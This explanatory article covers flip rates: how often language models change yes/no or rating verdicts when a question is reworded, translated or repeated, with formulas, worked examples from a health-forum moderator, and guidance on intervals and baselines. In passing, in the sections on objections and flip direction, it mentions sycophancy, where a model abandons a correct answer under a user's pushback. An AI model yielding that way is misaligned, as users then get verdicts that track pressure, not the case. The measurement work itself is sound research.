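# Flip rates: measuring whether a language model keeps its judgement when a question is reworded

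## What does it mean for a model to keep its judgement when a question is reworded?

A flip rate is the share of questions on which a language model changes its answer when the question is reworded or translated in a way that should preserve its meaning. Researchers use it to measure how much a model's verdict depends on the phrasing rather than the case itself.

Suppose the moderator of a health forum uses a language model to screen out posts that contain medical advice. One post reads "Honey did more for my cough than the syrup." The model answers yes when asked "Does this post contain medical advice?" and no when asked "Is there medical advice in this post?" The two phrasings express a single underlying question, called an *item*, and the second phrasing is a *rewording* of it (many papers say *paraphrase*). A *judgement* is the verdict that a model gives from a fixed set of answers, such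 as yes/no, A/B or a rating, apart from any explanation that comes with it. A *flip* is a change of judgement between two presentations of the same item.

The post and the forum's rule are the same in both questions, so whether the post stays up depends on which wording the moderator typed into the settings. The moderator will probably never find out, because a screen like this normally runs on only one wording. A researcher who publishes a model's survey answers as its position has the same problem, and has no rule book to check an opinion against. With an automatic grader, rewording can create a false trend. If a school tidies up the wording of its marking instructions between two batches of essays and the pass rate rises, the second batch may be no better than the first, because the new wording may have changed the results for borderline essays.

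### How a model arrives at an answer

A *prompt* is all the text the model receives. It includes the question, the post, instructions about the form of the answer, and often a preamble that the user never sees. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer is therefore a draw from a probability distribution. If "yes" has a probability of 60% for the honey post and "no" has 40%, running the same prompt ten times will give about six yeses and four noes.

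A setting named *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Most models turn their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and temperature enters there. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities for the honey post split 60 to 40. The same scores give 88 to 12 at $T = 0.2$ and 57 to 43 at $T = 1.4$. A University of New Mexico teaching page describes this as the distribution sharpening at low temperature and flattening at high temperature.

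At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most likely token. The honey post should now get a yes every time. But this setting hides the margin between "yes" and "no". An item at 51 to 49 and an item at 99 to 1 both return yes, but a rewording that takes two points off "yes" flips the answer only for the first.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the cause to rounding. A computer keeps only so many digits of a number, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in batches, and the size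 of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers for each request. The server's load, which users can't see or control, therefore slightly changes the probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, that change can determine which is more probable.

A graphics chip gives consistent results as long as the whole batch is the same, but for any one user the batch hardly ever is. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this consistency with a short test in which a chip repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. The test is evidence against the more common explanation for varying outputs, which is that the chip's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

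How much this matters depends on the item. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several chips, models and batch sizes. The effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes the honey post. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the serving software SGLang, describes a mode that makes output reproducible but slows the system by about 34% on average.

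Users cannot set the temperature on some newer models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this of GPT-5, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error for any value other than the default. Anyone who wants to know how firm a verdict from these models is has to send the question several times and count how often each verdict comes back.

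### Benchmarks, accuracy and LLM judges

Most published comparisons of language models are based on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions with an answer key. A model's *accuracy* is the percentage of questions it gets right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematical problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). On the original wordings, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA and 94.0% on GSM8K. A benchmark normally includes only its author's wording of each question, so strictly speaking the 94.0% describes how GPT-4.1 does on those wordings.

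The honey post has no answer key, and sensible moderators could disagree about it. The same is true of many questions that people now give to models, such as whether a comment is abusive or an argument is fair. We can't measure accuracy on these questions, but we can count flips, because that only requires comparing two answers with each other. The comparison is trivial when the answers come from a fixed set, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* notes of multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter. With free text, a reader has to decide whether two differently worded replies give the same verdict.

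That reader is often another model. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or compares texts, usually the outputs of other models. Researchers test judges for flips, because flips in a judge's verdicts change other models' scores, and they also use judges to run the tests. Faghih and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1-mini to check that each rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original question. This check is somewhat circular, because it relies on the kind of model whose sensitivity to wording is in doubt. They also used a different program to check that each wording logically implied the other, and human annotators read about 1,250 of the pairs.

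### Four occasions for a changed answer

Suppose the moderator gets a yes on the honey post and later a no. The meaning of the change depends on what happened between the two answers.

The moderator may have sent the identical prompt again. The input is the same, so the change comes from random sampling or from the server. Both also affect every other comparison, because a reworded question is also a new request. Some of the flips that appear after a rewording would therefore have appeared without it.

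A good rewording in the same language changes the input but not the question. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough comparison between altering a prompt and simply repeating it. At temperature 0 with identical prompts, the share of runs that produced a distinct text was about 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. With altered prompts, it rose to 0.57 and 0.27. These are not flip rates, because two replies can differ in text while both mean yes, but they do suggest that altered wording changes the output of these two small models much more than repetition does. Faghih and colleagues tried to eliminate variation between repeated runs by always using the most likely token. This removes random sampling, but presumably not the variation from rounding in models they reached through a commercial service, such as GPT-4.1.

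Translation replaces every word. If the moderator asks "¿Contiene esta publicación consejos médicos?" and the answer changes to no, the reason may be that *consejos* covers slightly different things from *advice*, or that the model handles Spanish less well. The post may also have been so close to the boundary that any change to the question would have changed the answer. A rewording in English may also alter the meaning, but an English-speaking moderator can at least read both versions.

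The last possibility is that the moderator objected to the yes, writing "Are you sure? That's just someone's experience", and the model switched to no. The input now includes a person's disagreement and the reason for it, so changing the verdict may be the right response. A model would be useless if it gave way to every objection or to none. A rewording adds no new reason, so it doesn't justify a different verdict.

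Flip rates measure how often a model's verdict changes when a question is reworded or translated. Repeating the question in the same words gives a baseline for comparison. Raising objections tests whether the model keeps its verdict under pressure, which it may fail to do even if its answers never vary with the phrasing.

### Where the test comes from

The idea came into language technology from software engineering. Programmers often have to test a program without knowing the correct output. In a *metamorphic test*, they change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this for language software as the *invariance test*, in which the change should have no effect. The tester needs neither correct answers nor access to the model's internals. One of their tests swapped place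 names in tweets about airlines, for example Cuba for Canada, which should not alter whether a tweet is classified as positive or negative. The swap changed the classification in 20.8% of cases for Google's commercial service and 7.0% for Microsoft's. A year later, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied the same principle to factual knowledge. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations between things. For example, "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ..." should both be completed with the same television network. They then counted how often a model filled the gap in two such sentences with the same name. The best model, BERT-large, did so for 61.1% of the pairs, even though the researchers had made the task easier by restricting the models to a list of plausible answers.

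Replacing Canada with Cuba changes what the tweet says but should not change its tone, whereas the two sentences about Seinfeld are supposed to mean the same thing. Present-day flip rates developed from the stricter Seinfeld test. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the gap-filling test to models trained on many languages.

BERT and similar models filled gaps in sentences and did not hold conversations, so these percentages are weak evidence about chatbots. Faghih and colleagues, who place their work in the same line of research, tested 13 models that write out their answers: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two small Llama models, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3. All of them predate GPT-5. The problem was smaller in some cases but had not disappeared. When the same question was worded in different ways, GPT-4.1's answers received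 at least two different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) on 29.7% of the SimpleQA questions. On MATH-500, where answers are more clear-cut, it gave both right and wrong answers to 7.7% of the questions.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it on the same thing gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what the user wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, because a person of 70 kilos sees 72 every time, but it isn't valid for finding out what that person weighs. It still works for ranking a family by weight or detecting the loss of a kilo. Similarly, a grader that marks every essay half a point too high gives the wrong scores but still puts the essays in the right order.

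A scale with a stuck needle is worse, because it shows the same number whoever is standing on it. Elazar and colleagues tested a similar baseline, which ignored the question and always gave the most common answer for the relation. Their definition of consistency leaves out correctness, which they measured separately. The baseline was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, while BERT-large was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. No real model they tested was as consistent as the baseline. A model that answers yes to every post on the health forum would likewise never flip.

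If an item has one right answer and a model gives opposite judgements on two faithful wordings of it, one of the judgements is wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. Matching judgements don't show that the model is right, because both can be wrong.

In an opinion survey, the questionnaire is the measuring instrument and the model is what it measures. If the model's answer changes between two wordings, the questionnaire may be badly made, or the model may have no settled position to measure. Distinguishing these explanations requires several wordings of each item and several runs of each wording, not just one pair of answers.

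## How is a flip rate calculated?

An item with two wordings allows only one comparison, but with three or more, researchers have to choose which answers to compare. Published studies differ in this choice but use the same name for the result.

Suppose the health forum's model judges four posts. For each post, it answers Y (yes) or N (no) to the original question and to three rewordings.

| Post | Original | Rewordings | Rewordings that differ from the original | Pairs of wordings that differ | Majority of the rewordings |
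|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | Y Y Y | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 | Y |
| 2 | Y | N Y Y | 1 of 3 | 3 of 6 | Y |
| 3 | N | N Y N | 1 of 3 | 3 of 6 | N |
| 4 | Y | N N N | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | N |

In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of items and $k$ is the number of rewordings of each item. The answer to the original wording of item $i$ is $a_{i0}$, and the answer to its $j$-th rewording is $a_{ij}$. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false.

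### Four results from the same answers

The *any-flip rate* is the share of items on which at least one rewording gets a different answer from the original:

$$F_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \left[\,a_{ij} \neq a_{i0} \text{ for at least one } j\,\right]$$

Posts 2, 3 and 4 meet this condition, so the rate is 75%. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, defines its flip rate this way. This definition suits users who can't accept even one contradiction, but it counts post 2, where one rewording changed the judgement, the same as post 4, where all three did.

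*Flips per rewording* counts every rewording separately:

$$F_{\text{rew}} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[\,a_{ij} \neq a_{i0}\,\right]$$

The model's judgement changes on five of the twelve rewordings, which gives 42%. The gap between the two rates can be much wider for a single item. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives the example of a question with four rewordings, one of which flips. That question counts as 100% in the average under the any-flip rate and as 25% under flips per rewording.

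Flips per rewording also depends on which wording came first. If the moderator had started with the third rewording and tried the original wording later, post 4 would have contributed one flip instead of three, and the overall rate would have been 25%. The any-flip rate would still be 75%, because it only counts whether all the answers for a post agree, which doesn't depend on their order.

The *pairwise flip rate* gives the original no special role. With $n = k + 1$ wordings, an item has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the rate is the average share of those pairs that disagree:

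$$F_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{0 \le j < l \le k} \left[\,a_{ij} \neq a_{il}\,\right]$$

In the table, 9 of 24 pairs differ, or 37.5%. This is the chance that two moderators who phrase the question differently get different verdicts on the same post. Faghih and colleagues report a variant that lets both moderators pick the same wording, which lowers the result to 28% here. Multiplying their figure by $n/(n-1)$ converts it to the pairwise rate. The choice between the pairwise rate and the any-flip rate may matter little for ranking models, since the two had a correlation of 0.94 on 500 PSF-Med questions.

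The *mismatch rate* compares the original answer with the majority answer of the rewordings, $m_i$:

$$F_{\text{mis}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \left[\,a_{i0} \neq m_i\,\right]$$

Only post 4 counts, so the rate is 25%. A mismatch means the original wording got a different judgement from the rewordings. The rate does not count the single dissenting rewording in each of posts 2 and 3.

The moderator could therefore publish a flip rate of 75%, 42%, 37.5% or 25% from the same answers. Real results vary as much. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1's answers to different wordings received conflicting grades on 15.05% of the questions, while Faghih and colleagues report a mismatch rate of 3.09% for the model.

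### The direction of a flip

With an answer key, a researcher can also separate the *correctness flips*, in which a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. Each direction has its own denominator:

$$F_{R \to W} = \frac{\text{wrong answers to rewordings of items first answered right}}{\text{all rewordings of items first answered right}}$$

$$F_{W \to R} = \frac{\text{right answers to rewordings of items first answered wrong}}{\text{all rewordings of items first answered wrong}}$$

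Suppose the forum's owner rules that the correct answers for the four posts are Y, Y, N and Y. The model was right every time on the original wording, and all five flips are losses. The right-to-wrong rate is 5 out of 12, and accuracy falls from 100% to 58%. Now suppose that the owner decides post 4 contains no medical advice after all. The same answers give a right-to-wrong rate of 2 out of 9 and a wrong-to-right rate of 3 out of 3, and accuracy rises from 75% to 83%. If $A$ is the accuracy on the original wordings, the change in accuracy is

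$$(1-A)\,F_{W \to R} - A\,F_{R \to W}$$

Faghih and colleagues calculate directional rates from the majority answer instead of from each rewording. Under the owner's second ruling, the right-to-wrong rate is then 0%, because the majority answers for posts 2 and 3 don't change.

A change in accuracy is one example of a *net shift*, which is what remains after flips in opposite directions cancel. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares the usual way of scoring answer options with a method that scores several phrasings of each option and keeps the best. It gives counts for a model with about a billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In English, 102 answers went from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. In Spanish, the counts were 126 and 124, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points. The model flipped on 251 questions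 in English and 250 in Spanish, but the Spanish flips barely changed accuracy because they nearly cancelled.

The same problem affects tests in which a user objects to the model's answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single flip rate combines cases where the model corrects a mistake with cases where it gives up a correct answer.

### The number of wordings

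More wordings provide more chances to catch a disagreement. Suppose a model answers yes to a randomly chosen wording of an item with probability $p$, independently each time. All $n$ wordings get a yes with probability $p^n$ and a no with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.9$, the expected rates are as follows.

| Wordings, including the original | Any-flip rate | Pairwise flip rate | Mismatch rate |
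|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 34% | 18% | 12% |
| 6 | 47% | 18% | 11% |
| 12 | 72% | 18% | 10% |

The model is the same in every row. Its any-flip rate quadruples because the researcher wrote more rewordings, and its mismatch rate falls because a larger vote is less likely to go the wrong way. The pairwise rate and flips per rewording, which have the same expected value here, don't change.

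Real items differ in $p$, and those with $p$ close to 1 rarely flip under any number of rewordings, so the any-flip rate of a whole benchmark usually rises more slowly than this. It still rises as rewordings are added. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* that models gave more distinct answers with each additional rewording.

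This can distort comparisons within one study. PSF-Med averages 2.7 rewordings per question for its X-rays from Boston and 4.0 for those from Valencia, so a model that is equally steady on both sets would have a higher any-flip rate on the Valencia images. Stricter quality checks can also distort comparisons, because they remove rewordings. When Faghih and colleagues required two models to approve each rewording of a GSM8K question, the average number of rewordings fell from 8.44 to 4.37 with one pair of checkers.

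A researcher who has kept the individual answers can correct for this. If an item has $n$ wordings and $y$ of them got a yes, the chance that $m$ wordings drawn from them disagree somewhere is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{y}{m} + \binom{n-y}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

where $\binom{n}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ things out of $n$. Averaged over items, this is the pairwise flip rate for $m = 2$ and the any-flip rate for $m = n$. A study with six wordings can therefore state what it would have found, on average, with three.

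### Options, refusals and ratings

A model that guesses at random gives different answers to two wordings of a question half the time if the options are yes and no, and three quarters of the time if there are four options. A flip rate of 40% is therefore close to guessing on a yes/no test but far from it on a four-option test.

Accuracy also limits the any-flip rate. If each item has one right answer, an item that flips must have at least one wrong answer among its $n$ wordings, so the rate can't exceed $n(1-A)$, where $A$ is now the accuracy over all the wordings. A similar limit applies when researchers shuffle the answer options instead of rewording the question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives this limit as $\min(1, K(1-A))$ for $K$ options, so at 90% accuracy the rate can't exceed 20% with two options or 40% with four. The paper therefore also calculates a *scaled flip rate*,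 which is the flip rate divided by its limit.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two LLM judges compare the same pairs of texts 50 times each, and defined the flip rate as the share of trials that did not return the most common verdict. The highest possible flip rate is 50% with two verdicts and about 67% with three, and these judges had three because they could declare a tie. One task reached 56% with GPT-4.1-mini, which means the most common verdict came up in 44% of the trials. Yagubyan describes this as worse than an even split, but that is only true of a split between two verdicts. The flip rate also differs from the chance that two runs will disagree. With two verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs will disagree 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$).

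A majority vote can tie if the number of rewordings is even, so a researcher needs a rule for cases such as two yeses and two noes. The result can also depend on whether the original answer is counted. If the original answer is yes and three rewordings get no, no and yes, the majority of the rewordings is no, but the four answers together are tied.

The treatment of refusals can matter more than any of this. Suppose that, in a test of 100 items with one rewording each, the answer changes between yes and no on 6 items, and on 10 others the model answers one wording and declines the other. Leaving out the 10 gives a flip rate of 6.7%, while counting a refusal as a third answer gives 16%. The PSF-Med study excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses because the model had hedged ("possibly"), refused, strayed off the topic or replied in some other way the software couldn't read. This probably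 makes the models look steadier than they were, since a rewording that turns a firm yes into "possibly" has had an effect. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which gives models personality questionnaires under two different prompts, compares the rates of non-answers separately from the scores, so readers can see both effects.

With ratings, the researcher must decide how large a change counts as a flip. Suppose an LLM judge rates four essays 3, 4, 2 and 5 on one wording of the marking instructions and 4, 4, 3 and 2 on another. If any change is a flip, the rate is 75%. If the pass mark is 4 and only a change between pass and fail counts, it is 50%. If the rating has to move by more than one point, it is 25%. The average size of the change is 1.25 points, which takes the size of every change into account and needs no cut-off. The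 average signed change is −0.25, which shows only that ratings were slightly lower overall with the second wording.

Yes/no answers have a hidden cut-off too, at the point where yes becomes more probable than no. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) shows that this cut-off can hide large shifts in probability. It tested how facts about people's lives move a model towards one of two candidates in a medical allocation decision. The flips came from added information rather than rewording, but the flip rate is calculated the same way. For the fact of being a caregiver, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in probability of the four models but a flip rate of only 19%, against 81% for GPT-5-mini. In some of DeepSeek's cases, the candidate's probability started so far below 50% that it stayed below 50% even after a large increase.

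If a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can directly measure how far rewording a question shifts the model's answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan use the *margin*, $\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}$, which is positive when yes is more probable than no. For one X-ray, MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, had a margin of 8.75 on "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 on "Is pleural fluid present?" This is a flip, but a fall from 8.75 to 0.5 would have been nearly as large without counting as one.

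### Correcting for chance

If a model answers no to almost everything, two wordings will agree most of the time whatever the model has understood. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed share of items on which two sets of answers agree, which is one minus the flip rate. Let $p_e$ be the agreement expected if the two sets were unrelated but kept their proportions of yes and no. As *Beyond kappa* sets out for two possible answers, $p_e$ is the product of the two shares of yes plus the product of the two shares of no. Then

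$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose the moderator tries two wordings on 100 posts, and the model answers yes to 5 posts under each wording, with no post getting a yes both times. Then 10 posts flip and 90 get a no both times, so the flip rate is 10%. Expected agreement is $0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.905$, slightly above the observed 0.90, and kappa is −0.05. On another forum, the model answers yes to 50 posts under each wording and again flips on 10 of the 100. Expected agreement is now 0.50, and kappa is 0.80.

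Statisticians call the first result the kappa paradox, because agreement is high and kappa is low. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases, including one with a negative kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that the paradox affects all measures of this type, so switching to a version for more than two sets of answers doesn't avoid it. The low kappa is informative in the first forum, though some researchers treat the paradox as a defect in kappa. The moderator wants the model to find the few posts with medical advice, and the two wordings picked out completely different posts. The flip rate was still low because each wording produced only 5 yeses, so there could be at most 10 flips.

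A few rare answers can change kappa substantially. To address this, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), which compares three versions of a prompt for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries, calculates kappa separately for each pair of prompts and each type of fact, and filters out types whose answers are too lopsided. Kappa can't be calculated for a model that answers no to every post, because $1 - p_e$ is zero. A flip rate and a kappa are easier to interpret when reported together, along with the share of each answer.

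### How certain is the figure?

A flip rate from a sample of items is an estimate of the rate on all items of that kind. For a rate $f$ measured on $N$ independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error and 95% interval:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}, \qquad f \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

MedGemma-4B flipped on 23 of 158 questions, or 14.6%, in Sadanandan and Behzadan's study. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.1% to 20.1%, so another model with a flip rate of 11% on a similar set might be no steadier.

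This formula fails for small samples and extreme rates. If a model doesn't flip on any of 20 items, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model never flips. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Among the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$:

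$$\frac{f + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

For no flips in 20 items it runs from 0% to 16%.

Both formulas assume that each observation is independent. The any-flip rate and the mismatch rate meet this assumption if the items are unrelated, because each item supplies one result. Flips per rewording and the pairwise rate don't, because an item that flips on one rewording is more likely to flip on others. Suppose a model is tested on 100 items with ten rewordings each, and it flips on every rewording of 20 items and on none of the others. The flip rate is 20%, and treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. But the ten results for each item are identical, so the margin should be based on 100 items, which makes it about 8 points.

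Miller measured this error on ordinary accuracy scores for Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, treating the versions of a problem as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, grouping made it 3.05 times as large.

The simplest remedy is to *bootstrap* over items. The researcher draws $N$ items at random from the original $N$, allowing repeats, and includes every answer for each drawn item. The researcher then calculates the flip rate for this new set, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single answers instead would break up the groups and make the range too narrow again. In Yagubyan's results, GPT-4o-mini had an average flip rate of 13.3% over 29 tasks, with a bootstrap interval from 7.7% to 19.4%.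 If its 1,450 verdicts had been independent, the interval would have run from about 11.5% to 15%.

Resampling can't make up for having too few items. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals adjusted for groups were also too narrow on small benchmarks. And since the bootstrap reuses the same rewordings, the interval doesn't account for how the flip rate might have differed if someone else had written them.

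To compare two models on the same items, Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item and calculating the interval from those differences. The same items tend to be difficult for different models, and this method removes that shared variation.

### What makes two flip rates comparable

Sadanandan and Behzadan's two papers contain three flip rates for MedGemma-4B on X-rays from the same Boston collection. The rate is 14.6% on the set of 158 questions, 18.2% on 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, and 6.7% on the whole Boston part of PSF-Med, which has 3,266 questions. If the 3,266 include the 2,499, the flips among the 2,499 alone would make the any-flip rate for the whole set at least 13.9%. In that case the 6.7% must be a different measure, presumably flips per rewording. The table's caption does call the figures "per-paraphrase", although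 the text defines the any-flip rate.

Publishing every individual answer would settle such questions, because readers could calculate whichever rate they needed. A report that gives only a summary has to state:

- which formula it uses, and whether the original has a vote in any majority;
- how many items there are, how many wordings each has, and whether that number varies;
- what the answer options are, how often the model chose each one, and how large a change in a rating counts as a flip;
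- what happened to ties, refusals and unreadable replies, and how many there were;
- how it calculated the interval, and whether it resampled items or answers;
- which version of the model answered, at what temperature, and how many times it answered each wording.

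## How often would the answer change without any rewording?

The honey post gets a yes 60% of the time. If the moderator sends the identical prompt twice, the two answers differ 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). So if the moderator rewords the question between the two requests and the answer changes, they have learned very little about the effect of the wording.

The *repeat flip rate* is how often the answer changes when someone sends the identical prompt again. The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate under rewording minus the repeat flip rate, so researchers can't calculate it unless they also repeat prompts.

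### How much answers vary on an identical prompt

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each one was true. They sent every prompt ten times, to GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and to GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. GPT-5 mini's answer changed at least once on 13.2% of the hypotheses, compared with 19.8% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. In the abstract, they describe its consistency as poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses had at least one wrong answer, but that count includes the 13.9% on which its answer never changed.

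These are any-flip rates over ten runs, so they overstate how often two runs disagree. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 9 disagree when the answers split 9 to 1, and 25 disagree when they split 5 to 5. GPT-5 mini's chance of changing its answer between two runs was therefore between 2.6% and 7.3%. It also tended to call every hypothesis true, which probably kept its flip rate down. It was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support.

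LLM judges can vary much more. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open-weight models the same prompts three times. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, so two of its runs would disagree in 26% to 39% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 were less consistent. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle more than two sets of answers, was 0.56 for Qwen, 0.51 for the DeepSeek model and 0.27 for Llama. All three were more consistent on a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was faithful to its source, with scores of 0.79, 0.63 and 0.33 respectively.

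Turning off random sampling is the obvious remedy, but Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it makes judges agree less with human raters. Their results support a weaker claim, that turning off sampling barely lowers accuracy compared with a single sampled run, and that most of the loss comes from not voting across several runs. On the summary task, Qwen's accuracy against human labels was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% in an average sampled run and 80.6% when the three sampled runs were combined by vote. The other two models show the same pattern.

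In Yagubyan's experiment, which ran 50 trials per task, the variation was uneven across tasks. Averaged over the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 13.6% of trials differed from the most common verdict, but on the median task only 4% did for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge had 8 tasks out of 29 on which more than 20% of trials differed. No trials differed on 8 tasks for one judge and 10 for the other. The order of the two texts changed at random between trials, so the prompts weren't strictly identical, and a judge that favours whichever text comes first would look unstable. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely than in ordinary use. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

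A majority vote over several runs reduces this noise. To find how many runs are enough, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 trials and checked how often the majority of the sample matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, 3 trials reached 90%, and 11 reached 95%. These are averages over all the tasks. The 15 least stable tasks needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 trials fell short of 95%. (The abstract gives 15 as though it were the number for 95%.) The number of votes needed rises steeply as an item approaches an even split. If a model answers yes 56% of the time, it takes about 185 votes to have a 95% chance of a yes majority.

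### Subtracting the baseline

Suppose an item gets a yes with probability $a$ under wording A and $b$ under wording B, and each run is independent. The two wordings disagree if A gets a yes and B a no, or the other way round:

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

Two runs of wording A disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two runs of wording B with probability $2b(1-b)$. The mean of the two is the repeat flip rate:

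$$a(1-a) + b(1-b)$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the excess flip rate:

$$a + b - 2ab - (a - a^2 + b - b^2) = a^2 - 2ab + b^2 = (a-b)^2$$

Suppose the forum's model answers yes with a probability of 0.9 to "Does this post contain medical advice?" and 0.7 to "Is there medical advice in this post?" Its answers to the two wordings differ 34% of the time. When the same wording is asked twice, the answers differ 30% of the time, averaged across the two wordings. Rewording therefore adds 4 percentage points of disagreement, although it changes the probability of a yes by 20 points.

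An excess flip rate is therefore easy to misread as a small effect. Its square root is in the same units as the shift in probability, so an excess of 4% corresponds to a typical shift of 20 percentage points. Shifts on individual items can differ greatly from this, because the excess for a whole benchmark is the average of the squared shifts. The excess would also be 4% if rewording completely reversed the verdict on 4% of the items and had no effect on the others.

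The moderator needs to repeat both wordings. Repeating only the first gives a baseline of 18% and an apparent excess of 16%. Repeating only the second gives a baseline of 42% and an apparent excess of −8%, as if rewording made the model steadier. With both baselines, the expected excess can't be negative, so a negative result must come from chance or from runs that weren't independent.

The excess also depends on temperature. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering yes to a post under one wording and a 40% chance under the other. At temperature 1, the excess is 4%. At temperature 0.2, the same scores give chances of about 88% and 12%, and the excess is nearly 60%. At temperature 0, the model always answers yes to one wording and no to the other, so the excess is 100%. For the post with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the excess instead falls from 4% at temperature 1 to zero at temperature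 0, because yes is the more likely answer under both wordings. Subtracting the baseline removes the flips that randomness would have caused anyway, but it doesn't show what the excess would have been at another temperature.

Because the excess is a small difference between two larger rates, measuring it takes many items. If every item had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 under wordings A and B, a researcher who ran each wording twice but compared only the first answers across wordings would typically need about 540 items for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Comparing both answers to A with both answers to B reduces this to about 230 items without more requests to the model.

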